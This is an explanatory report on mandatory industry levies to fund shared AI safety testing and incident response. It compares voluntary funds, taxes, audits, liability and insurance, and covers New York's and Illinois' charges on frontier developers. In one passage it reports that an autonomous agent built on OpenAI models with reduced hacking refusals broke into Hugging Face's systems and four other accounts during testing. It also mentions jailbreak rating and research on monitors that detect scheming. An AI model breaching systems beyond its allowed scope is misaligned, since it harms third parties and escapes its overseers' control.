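# Mandatory industry levies to fund shared AI safety infrastructure

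## What is an AI safety levy, and who pays for shared safety work now?

An AI safety levy is a payment that the law requires from AI developers and reserves for safety work that serves the whole industry and the public, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities or responding when a model causes harm. Industries such as farming and nuclear power have paid levies for decades. AI levies are still mostly proposals, although New York's charge on large frontier developers (roughly, the biggest companies that train the most capable models) takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, governments, philanthropists and developers that contribute voluntarily provide most of the money for shared safety work.

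### How a levy differs from other payments

A levy differs from a gift in that a state can enforce it. The £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, was a pledge that nobody could have enforced. The UK government announced it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Trade association dues are similar to donations in this respect, because a company owes them while it is a member but can resign.

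A levy is compulsory, like a general tax, but only the firms of one industry pay it, and the legislature fixes its purpose in advance. General taxes fund whatever the legislature later decides to buy, and a company that pays corporation tax has no claim to any particular service in return. A regulatory fee is tied to the cost of regulating or serving those who pay it. For instance, a firm that applies for a licence pays for the examination of its application.

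These categories overlap. "Levy" describes how a payment works, and a levy may legally count as either a tax or a regulatory fee. American courts have a test for telling the two apart, and different limits apply to each.

A firm must pay a levy however well it behaves. A fine is also compulsory, but it is a punishment for breaking the law, so a firm can avoid it by obeying.

### What the money would buy

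Shared safety infrastructure is capacity for evaluation and incident response that serves the whole industry and the public, unlike one company's internal safety team.

Evaluation means testing a model, ideally before release, to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators need test suites, which are sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. They also need secure facilities, because testing a model's hacking ability requires giving it systems to attack while keeping it inside the test environment. Finally, they need experts in this kind of testing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

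Every large developer can test its own models, but one reason to share the work is to make results comparable. When the UK government set up its institute, it argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. It also argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This limits what an industry-run fund could buy, however much money it had.

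Firms already build some cheap shared infrastructure voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published a common method for rating jailbreaks, the reproducible techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, two organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and patch less serious ones first. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A written method like this costs little to copy, but a secure test facility needs a permanent staff, which makes it harder to fund.

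Incident response starts after something has gone wrong. Reporting channels let victims, developers and outside researchers tell someone who can act. Databases keep the reports in a common form so other teams can check whether they face a known problem. Response teams investigate, warn others at risk and help contain the damage.

The firm whose model misbehaves is not the only one that needs this, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. It went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not announce until five days later that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face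 systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also broken into four accounts on four publicly available services, so OpenAI had further owners to notify.

Hugging Face had traces of the attack but didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't know that its models had caused this particular breach until it investigated. A shared reporting channel might have helped them link the attack to the models sooner, though nobody can show that it would have. The incident also connects the two kinds of infrastructure because it began in testing. OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models with reduced refusals of hacking requests, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

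### Government institutes

In the United States, the main public evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026), and FedScoop gives the same figure for each of the two previous years. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more funding, puts the fiscal 2026 appropriation for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at $1.85 billion. Of that, $55 million went to AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million.

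A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would raise the figure to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte thinks the level is too low. He told the July hearing that the real need was probably close to $100 million a year, which is ten times the present budget but only an informed guess. An amendment for that amount had come up in committee, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

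Besides its money troubles, the office had no permanent leader by November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff now had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the office more money. A levy could make the office's income steadier, but it would not by itself stop this kind of pressure, which works through appointments and reporting lines.

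(The office also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which brings the initials back to CAISI.)

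Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests leading systems before their public release and has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside work. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, gave it £240 million as part of a £2 billion settlement for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is about £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million. That is consistent with the Associated Press, which put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

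On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread over the same four years, the institute's annual budget will rise to about £90 million, which is more than Obernolte thinks the American office needs.

Both institutes depend on whatever funding a government decides to give them. British taxpayers also fund work that is needed mostly because of American companies' models, and tests done in London benefit people in other countries too.

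Public money for incident response is harder to isolate because it usually comes from general cybersecurity budgets. Britain's October package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to strengthen defences, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Both programmes defend computer systems in general, and neither is a dedicated response team for AI incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the companies did much of the work themselves. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, and OpenAI investigated its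 own models.

### What developers and philanthropists give

Developers and philanthropists have one visible shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023. It pays for independent research, including work towards standard evaluations by third parties. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the money came from the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

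The AI Safety Fund has raised a little over $10 million from four of the leading AI companies and four outside donors. That equals one year of CAISI's budget, and it has had to last for three years. The fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research received one to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. This is useful work that a levy might support, but the grants pay for individual projects, not the continuing costs of running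 a test facility. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research, and its announcement mentions no new contributions.

The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, whose members include the companies that gave the money, has managed the fund directly since then. There is no sign that this change has affected any grant, but it removed a layer of separation between the donors and the evaluators.

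Developers also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the British government's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye. The nominal value is much larger than the AI Safety Fund, but the credits can only be spent on the donors' own models, so they cannot pay for an evaluator's salary or the rent on a secure laboratory.

Developers fund much of the remaining work through private contracts with outside organisations that examine their models. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, fellows at two AI safety non-profits, criticise this arrangement in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They argue that many evaluators are small, and that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from one company has a reason to be lenient with it. Some staff may also hold shares in the developers or hope to work for them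 later. Koivula and Tlaie compare the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and that ignored signs of fraud. Their evidence comes from financial auditing, where research has found that such incentives bias findings towards management. They give no example of an AI evaluator softening a result, and no figures for the contracts or for philanthropy, which they call "unpredictable and insufficient".

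They propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. A single contribution at the bottom of that range would match CAISI's entire annual budget. But the plan is voluntary, and it relies on the Forum to persuade its members and perhaps to expand the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum still describes as a $10 million-plus initiative.

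Some AI companies already cooperate voluntarily on safety. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on how threats and vulnerabilities are shared in February 2026. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord with commitments on model controls and audits. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. But none of this obliges a company to pay next year, and a developer can free-ride by contributing nothing while still benefiting from the tests and warnings that others fund.

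### The legal questions

A levy would replace that choice with a duty to pay, and its legality depends on three questions. The most basic is whether a legislature may compel AI developers to fund work that also serves their competitors and the public. The second is whether support from most of the industry, or from a regulator, is enough to bind a firm that voted against the levy or never agreed to it. The third is whether a government that wants to use the expertise of private organisations such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and the Frontier Model Forum may give them compulsory payments collected from the companies they evaluate or from their members' competitors.

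## Why compel developers to pool money for safety?

A levy is worth its legal trouble only if developers would underfund shared safety work without one. The main argument that they would is that this work is a public good, meaning that one firm can use it without leaving less for others, and firms that have not paid are hard to exclude. Anyone can copy a published test, and a warning about a dangerous jailbreak protects every developer that reads it.

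### The free-rider problem

Suppose there are five developers, and every dollar spent on shared testing is worth 30 cents to each of them, perhaps because it saves them from each building the same tests or makes an industry-wide scandal less likely. The dollar then brings the group $1.50, but a firm that pays it alone gets only 30 cents back.

If all five firms pay $10 million, the fund has $50 million, which is worth $15 million to each firm, for a net gain of $5 million each. If one firm stops paying, the fund falls to $40 million, which is worth $12 million to each firm. The four that still pay each gain $2 million, while the one that stopped gains $12 million. Whatever the others do, a firm saves $10 million by not paying and gives up only $3 million in benefits. If all five work this out, none pays, and each misses the $5 million gain.

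A levy removes the option of not paying. In this example, a dissenting firm (one that voted against the levy or never agreed to it) still benefits because it gains $5 million instead of nothing, though it would prefer that only the others paid.

More generally, if there are n developers and each gains b dollars from every dollar spent, no developer gains by paying alone when b is below 1, but the group gains when n × b is above 1. In the example, b is 0.3 and n × b is 1.5.

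The argument depends on b, which nobody has measured for AI testing. If each developer gained only 15 cents per dollar contributed, the group would get back 75 cents and a levy would make the developers poorer overall. The levy might still be justified, because testing also benefits the people whom a dangerous model could harm. But the justification would then be that developers should pay for the risks they create, rather than that the levy buys them something they all want.

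Several writers have described parts of AI safety as a public good. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the idea to software that detects and constrains dangerous AI behaviour, which is hard to profit from because rivals can copy or reverse-engineer it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) similarly argues that when a firm shares a breakthrough in safety techniques, its competitors use for free what the firm paid to develop. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) described training data that makes models safer as a public good, but added that the cost of being careful depends on how consumers respond to safer products, which needed more study.

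Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. Arbel's own example is Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a valuable reputation for safety. In AI, a developer whose model invents fewer facts can expect to win business from its rivals. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that competition should produce plenty of investment against frequent, visible failures such as invented facts, but not against rare catastrophes, because buyers can hardly tell which developer has made them less likely. To show that developers neglect safety, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measures expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than figures on developers' spending.

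Competition can also have opposite effects on safety investment at different points in the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits. This theoretical result concerns product safety, not shared testing, but it suggests that a levy should fall on the companies that develop models rather than on everyone who sells an AI product.

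### Could a few large firms agree among themselves?

Five developers can negotiate much more easily than thousands of farmers, and they don't need all five to take part. In the example, a dollar contributed is worth $1.20 to any four of the firms together, so four can pay and still come out ahead. With only three, it is worth 90 cents to those paying, and they would do better to stop. Each member of a group of four therefore has a reason to stay, because it knows the other three will stop paying if it leaves.

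In the example, voluntary bargaining could produce a $40 million fund, compared with $50 million under a levy. That is a serious objection to compulsion. But the firm that stays out gains $12 million while the four that contribute gain $2 million each, so every firm wants to stay out, and they may spend years arguing over which one does. Real developers would also disagree about how much testing is worth to them, and each has a reason to understate it.

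One firm might even gain enough to pay for some testing by itself. Suppose the largest developer got $1.10 of the $1.50 and the other four got 10 cents each. The largest developer would fund some tests without any agreement, but later tests will probably add less. Once the next dollar brings it only 90 cents, it will stop, although that dollar may still be worth about $1.20 to the five together. The evaluators would also depend on a single developer for their income, which is a poor arrangement if they are supposed to test its models.

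A conditional pledge is a more promising solution. Each developer signs a contract to pay $10 million only if all five sign. A firm that refuses now gets nothing because no fund is created, and a firm that signs gains $5 million if the others do too. Many international treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries ratify them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses this comparison in a model of when AI researchers will follow shared norms that require some sacrifice.

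In a stronger version, called a dominant assurance contract, the organiser promises a small bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. A firm then does better by signing in either case, because it gets the bonus if the plan fails and the $5 million gain if it succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) cites the economic work on this idea. The organiser must be able to afford the bonuses, although in theory it never has to pay them.

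An all-or-nothing pledge is weak because the firms may not actually cancel the deal if one refuses. If one developer does refuse, the remaining four still gain $2 million each by going ahead without it. The fifth firm can predict this, so it may hold out in the hope that the others will rewrite the contract. The signatories would also have to negotiate again when the contract expired, or when a new developer became large enough to matter.

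Governments could give developers a reason to contribute by adding public money. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes quadratic finance, in which developers choose which safety projects to support and the government tops up each project. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Five contributions of $1 million would become $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million, while one contribution of $5 million would stay at $5 million. When all five developers pay equal amounts, a small extra contribution from any of them raises the total by about five times as much. A firm that gains 30 cents from each dollar of project funding would then gain about $1.50 from contributing an extra dollar. The plan funds the top-ups from the revenue of a public insurance programme for AI developers, so it could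 not run on voluntary contributions alone.

Even if bargaining solved the free-rider problem among developers, it could still produce too little testing because it would leave out the benefits to the public. If each dollar of testing also brought a dollar of benefit to people outside the industry, its full value would be $2.50, but the five firms would negotiate over only $1.50 of that. They would have no reason to fund a test that, for each dollar spent, is worth 80 cents to them together and a dollar to everyone else.

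So far, developers have put little money into the AI Safety Fund. They may be free-riding, or they may believe that shared testing is worth little to them or that they get better value from their own safety teams.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger voluntary pool, the AI Assessment Fund. Each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry's investment. They estimate that a company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would pay $10 million to $50 million. This is close to what S&P 500 companies pay on average for auditing, so it would not be an unusual expense for a firm of that size.

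Under an arrangement called pooled payment, the fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so they would have no contract with the developer to lose if they reported bad news. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They think this would also reduce antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors pool money.

Pooled payment alone would not make evaluators independent, so the plan includes other rules. The fund would set minimum qualifications and approve test methods. Evaluators who work with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must. The plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

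These rules deal well with evaluators' dependence on their customers but do much less about free-riding. A company that spends $100 billion could save $50 million by staying out and still read whatever the fund published. A member that received a damaging assessment could leave. It is also hard to see how a voluntary fund would punish a company for retaliating, since the company can stop paying.

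Koivula and Tlaie's historical model is more encouraging. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs voluntarily founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first TÜV, now a large system of independent safety inspection. But an inspection mostly benefits the boiler's owner, and an association can refuse to inspect for non-members. The same is true of an assessment of one company's model, especially if customers or insurers start asking for it, but not of a public incident database or a published test suite. A voluntary fund might therefore pay for individual assessments reasonably well but do badly at funding the infrastructure behind them.

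### Other ways to make developers pay

If voluntary payment is not enough, governments can impose a levy, use general taxes, require each developer to buy an audit, or make developers responsible for each other's disasters through liability or insurance. The table compares these options.

| Instrument | Can a developer free-ride? | Who chooses the evaluators? | How stable is the funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
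| Levy | No, if the law covers it | The fund or a public agency | Rises and falls with the industry, but needs no yearly vote if the law allows automatic spending |
| General taxation | Yes, if it owes little tax | The government | Depends on yearly appropriations |
| Duty to buy an audit | Not on its own audit, but it can on shared work | Usually the developer | Steady demand for audits, with nothing set aside for shared work |
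| Shared residual liability | Yes, on prevention | Developers, if they hire any | No payments until a catastrophe |
| Compulsory insurance | Not if the law bans self-insurance | The insurer | Yearly premiums, which can jump after a large loss |

#### General taxation and the token tax

Public money already pays for CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers must pay their taxes, but some owe very little. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Other taxpayers cover the cost of testing their models. One can defend this arrangement because the public benefits from the tests, but it does not make the price of AI reflect its risks.

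A tax on sales would apply even to companies that lose money. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax large AI companies on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever brings in more. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models process. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would pay at least $300 million a year, which is 30 times CAISI's budget.

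The money from Casar's bill would pay for a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs in areas such as housing and child care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). None of it would go to safety testing. Other recent bills have similar aims. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create three taxes, including one on AI usage, for a fund that could retrain displaced workers, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, would raise money from AI infrastructure rather than tax AI use directly.

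Casar's bill resembles a levy because it charges one industry and reserves the money for a purpose. It shows that some legislators are willing to tax AI companies at rates far above what safety testing would need. But unless Congress changed that purpose, testing would still depend on annual appropriations.

Tax funding makes evaluators more independent of developers, who have no direct say over the evaluators' income. But politicians do have a say, and the reports of White House influence over CAISI suggest that this is a real drawback. A levy could avoid the yearly budget negotiation if the law let the evaluator spend the money without annual approval from Congress. Otherwise, the levy would be no more stable than tax funding.

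#### A duty to buy an audit

Instead of collecting a levy, a legislature could require each developer to hire an outside auditor, as Illinois has done. Every developer would then have to pay for an examination of its own models, but nobody would have a duty to build a common test suite, run an incident database or keep a response team ready. Auditors might develop some of these tools and recover the cost through their fees, although they would then have a commercial reason to keep them private.

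The larger problem is that developers would choose their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and compares it to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It lists an industry-wide levy among the alternatives and argues that even a small one could in some cases pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. It also reports little evidence on which funding model works best, apart from a few cases such as experiments in other industries.

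In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes combining an audit duty with a common fund. At first, government examiners with dedicated funding would do all the work. If a good market in private verifiers developed, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set percentage of its revenue from one developer. Each developer would still choose its verifier, but in the final stage the government would assign a second one, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This arrangement is weaker than full pooled payment, but it would make a lenient verifier easier to catch.

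#### Shared residual liability

Under Friedman's proposal, developers would pay only after a disaster. If one of them caused $100 billion in damage and could afford only $40 billion, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remaining $60 billion. Riskier firms would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the obligations of failed members.

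The aim is to fill a gap in ordinary liability. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Shared liability would give its competitors a reason to prevent that damage. Developers might then monitor each other, share safety tools or agree on outside audits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

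This would increase the value of shared testing to each firm, but it would not necessarily end free-riding. Suppose it doubled that value in the earlier example, from 30 to 60 cents per dollar. Any two developers could then profit by agreeing to pay, since each dollar would return $1.20 to the pair. But a firm that paid alone would still lose 40 cents on every dollar, and it would still prefer that the others pay.

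After Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, American nuclear reactor operators had to share the excess losses from a major accident, and they would pay only after one happened. Trout observes that they did not form a mutual insurer or an effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This is one case, but it closely matches Friedman's proposal, and the shared liability did not lead operators to cooperate in time.

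A developer might also take more risks if others will pay for some of the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others pay anything. But this could destroy a company whose expertise is needed to contain the damage, or let a less careful owner buy its assets. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on the underlying law, because if courts rarely hold developers liable, there will be no excess to share and little reason to monitor anyone.

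#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes developers pay some of the cost before a disaster happens. Trout, who works for an AI insurer but says it did not fund the research, proposes requiring the few frontier developers to buy insurance against specified catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the largest firms would then be insuring themselves.

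Few ordinary insurers would want this business. Trout expects, from conversations with them, that some would cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the sum insured, and that hardly any would go much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is several times the contribution to the AI Assessment Fund, although most of the premium would pay for carrying the risk rather than testing. Trout hopes the requirement would push developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies offer cover jointly.

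Either insurer would lose money if it missed dangerous practices, so it would have a better motive to find them than an auditor that wants to keep a client happy. It could refuse cover to developers that did not meet its conditions. Since it would probably be the only insurer in the market, it would also keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. Compulsory insurance is the closest of these instruments to a levy because, as Trout describes it, it forces developers to buy in to a joint venture on safety research.

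But an insurer is interested in losses it may have to pay for, so it has no reason to fund research that doesn't affect its customers' existing products, or to study harms that nobody could trace to a particular developer. It would also struggle to judge how risky each developer is, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, which would help with expertise but make the mutual somewhat less independent. A levy is a more direct way to fund an incident database that anyone can use, or a test facility that also serves governments.

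### The case against a levy

Any compulsory payment can make it harder for new firms to compete. A flat fee that Google would barely notice might pay for several researchers at a small company, and even a percentage charge takes cash from a firm that has not yet made a profit. The usual answer is to exempt firms below a threshold. ARI would cover only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This protects most entrants but also exempts some firms that benefit from the fund. A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it, so ARI wants the regulator to revise it regularly.

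A second danger is regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body meant to oversee them. A levy removes the individual contract between developer and evaluator, but an evaluator with five large payers still depends on them for its budget. If the levy is a percentage of revenue, a finding that keeps a major model off the market also reduces the evaluator's income. The payers may demand seats on the board, and could use them to favour tests that suit their own models and methods. ARI's safeguards for private verifiers, such as rotating staff and limiting moves between verifiers and developers, would help here too, as would keeping some evaluation capacity inside government. Trout raises the related concern that effective private oversight could stop governments from building their own expertise, which they would need to notice capture.

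One objection is substitution, where a developer pays the levy and cuts its own safety work. Of the objections, this one worries me most on safety and least on cost.

Under the free-rider model, a levy would replace some voluntary contributions. A company that already gives $4 million a year to shared projects has little reason to continue once it must pay $10 million, so the levy would add only $6 million. Cuts to internal safety teams would be worse, because only the developer can fix the faults that outside evaluators find in its model. Such cuts are also easy to make. Arbel notes that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time to a safety team, which later received only 1–2%.

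No AI levy has run long enough to show how developers would react. Much would depend on what they got in return. Trout argues that national compensation funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund create the worst incentives, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one and the fund covers the damage. The oil fund's main income is a fixed tax per barrel. A levy that funds testing would not compensate victims, so developers would remain liable for the harm they cause unless the legislature offered them protection as part of a deal. Under ARI's plan, its examinations would give developers no immunity from lawsuits.

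Arbel would avoid the problem by rewarding safety work, for instance with a tax credit for safety research or preference in government purchasing. A credit encourages the internal work that a levy might displace, and it is easier to pass in a Congress that dislikes regulation. But an ordinary credit is worth little to companies that owe no income tax, which according to Ramzanali include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the government would have to pay it in cash or let them save it for later. A credit would also leave each company to decide what to research, and would give none of them more reason to pay for a test facility that its competitors could use.

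## What do existing AI laws make developers pay?

New York and Illinois will begin charging the largest AI developers on 1 January 2027, but only for the cost of running each state's AI safety law. Neither charge pays for a shared test facility or an incident response team. The fee in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would cover even less. Under the Illinois law and the federal bill, developers must also choose and pay their own private auditors.

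### New York's RAISE Act

Section 1428 of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, imposes a charge on large frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the Act in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A large frontier developer is a firm that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small lab with very few sales can still be covered if it belongs to a large company.

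Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and is "paying the required share". A firm that trains a model in the state therefore has to pay even if it never sells the model, and so does a Californian company that offers its model to New Yorkers. The Act exempts academic research by accredited New York universities, and Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium.

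The next two subdivisions require a developer to renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The statement must give the developer's names and addresses and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50% or more.

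Subdivision 4 requires the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to divide the operating expenses of administering the Act among the large frontier developers in pro rata shares. These expenses include "all direct and indirect costs". The salary of an official who reads incident reports would be a direct cost, and part of the department's rent would be an indirect one. The subdivision sets no maximum, and developers have no vote on the total or how it is divided. The subdivision also does not specify what the shares should be in proportion to, so the department could divide the expenses by revenue, by computing power or equally.

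Under subdivision 5, after notice and a hearing, the state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct false information, which comes to $365,000 a year. For a developer that files but does not pay on time, the only penalty in this subdivision is "an amount equal to the assessments owed" ("assessment" is the statute's word for a firm's share). That could mean a second payment of the same size on top of the debt, or just the debt, in which case a developer would lose little by paying late.

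Elsewhere in the Act, the Attorney General can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. A disclosure statement seems to be such a document, but failure to pay is not among the violations that carry these penalties. A developer that registers and then refuses to pay would still violate the ban in subdivision 1, but section 1428 gives the state no express power to shut its model down. The state may take action against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

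Finally, the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. This costs almost nothing and makes it easy to notice if a well-known company is missing.

### The DIGIT office and its budget

A new office inside the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will run the system. It got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026, when he became deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

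The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the Act's computer systems and compliance team, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* on the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua. That is slightly more than CAISI's yearly budget, although DIGIT's main job is to review documents rather than test models. If the department recovered the whole sum equally from five developers, each would pay about $2.1 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Some of the money will build computer systems, so later bills could be smaller unless the office grows.

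The registration portal opened in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A compliance guide from later that month, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, warns companies that "assessment payments" need their attention but gives no amount, due date or formula. The guide is otherwise quite detailed, so the state had probably not decided how to calculate the payments by then. The Act lets DIGIT make rules to fill this gap.

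The department's existing rules for cryptocurrency firms suggest how billing might work. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process*, the department sends each licensed firm five bills for a fiscal year. Four are quarterly, each for about a quarter of the firm's expected annual amount, and the fifth corrects for what the department actually spent. A firm with a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter. If DIGIT used this process, expected to spend $10 million and charged five developers equally, each would pay $500,000 a quarter. If it then spent $11 million, each would owe another $200,000 in the final bill. The department doesn't have to bill AI developers this way, but it already has the staff and systems to do so.

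### The Illinois fee and audit

Illinois copied much of New York's section 1428. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of a large frontier developer and bars these developers from operating in the state without filing a statement and paying the fee. The money goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so a compulsory charge on AI developers can win bipartisan support, at least when it is a small part of a safety bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

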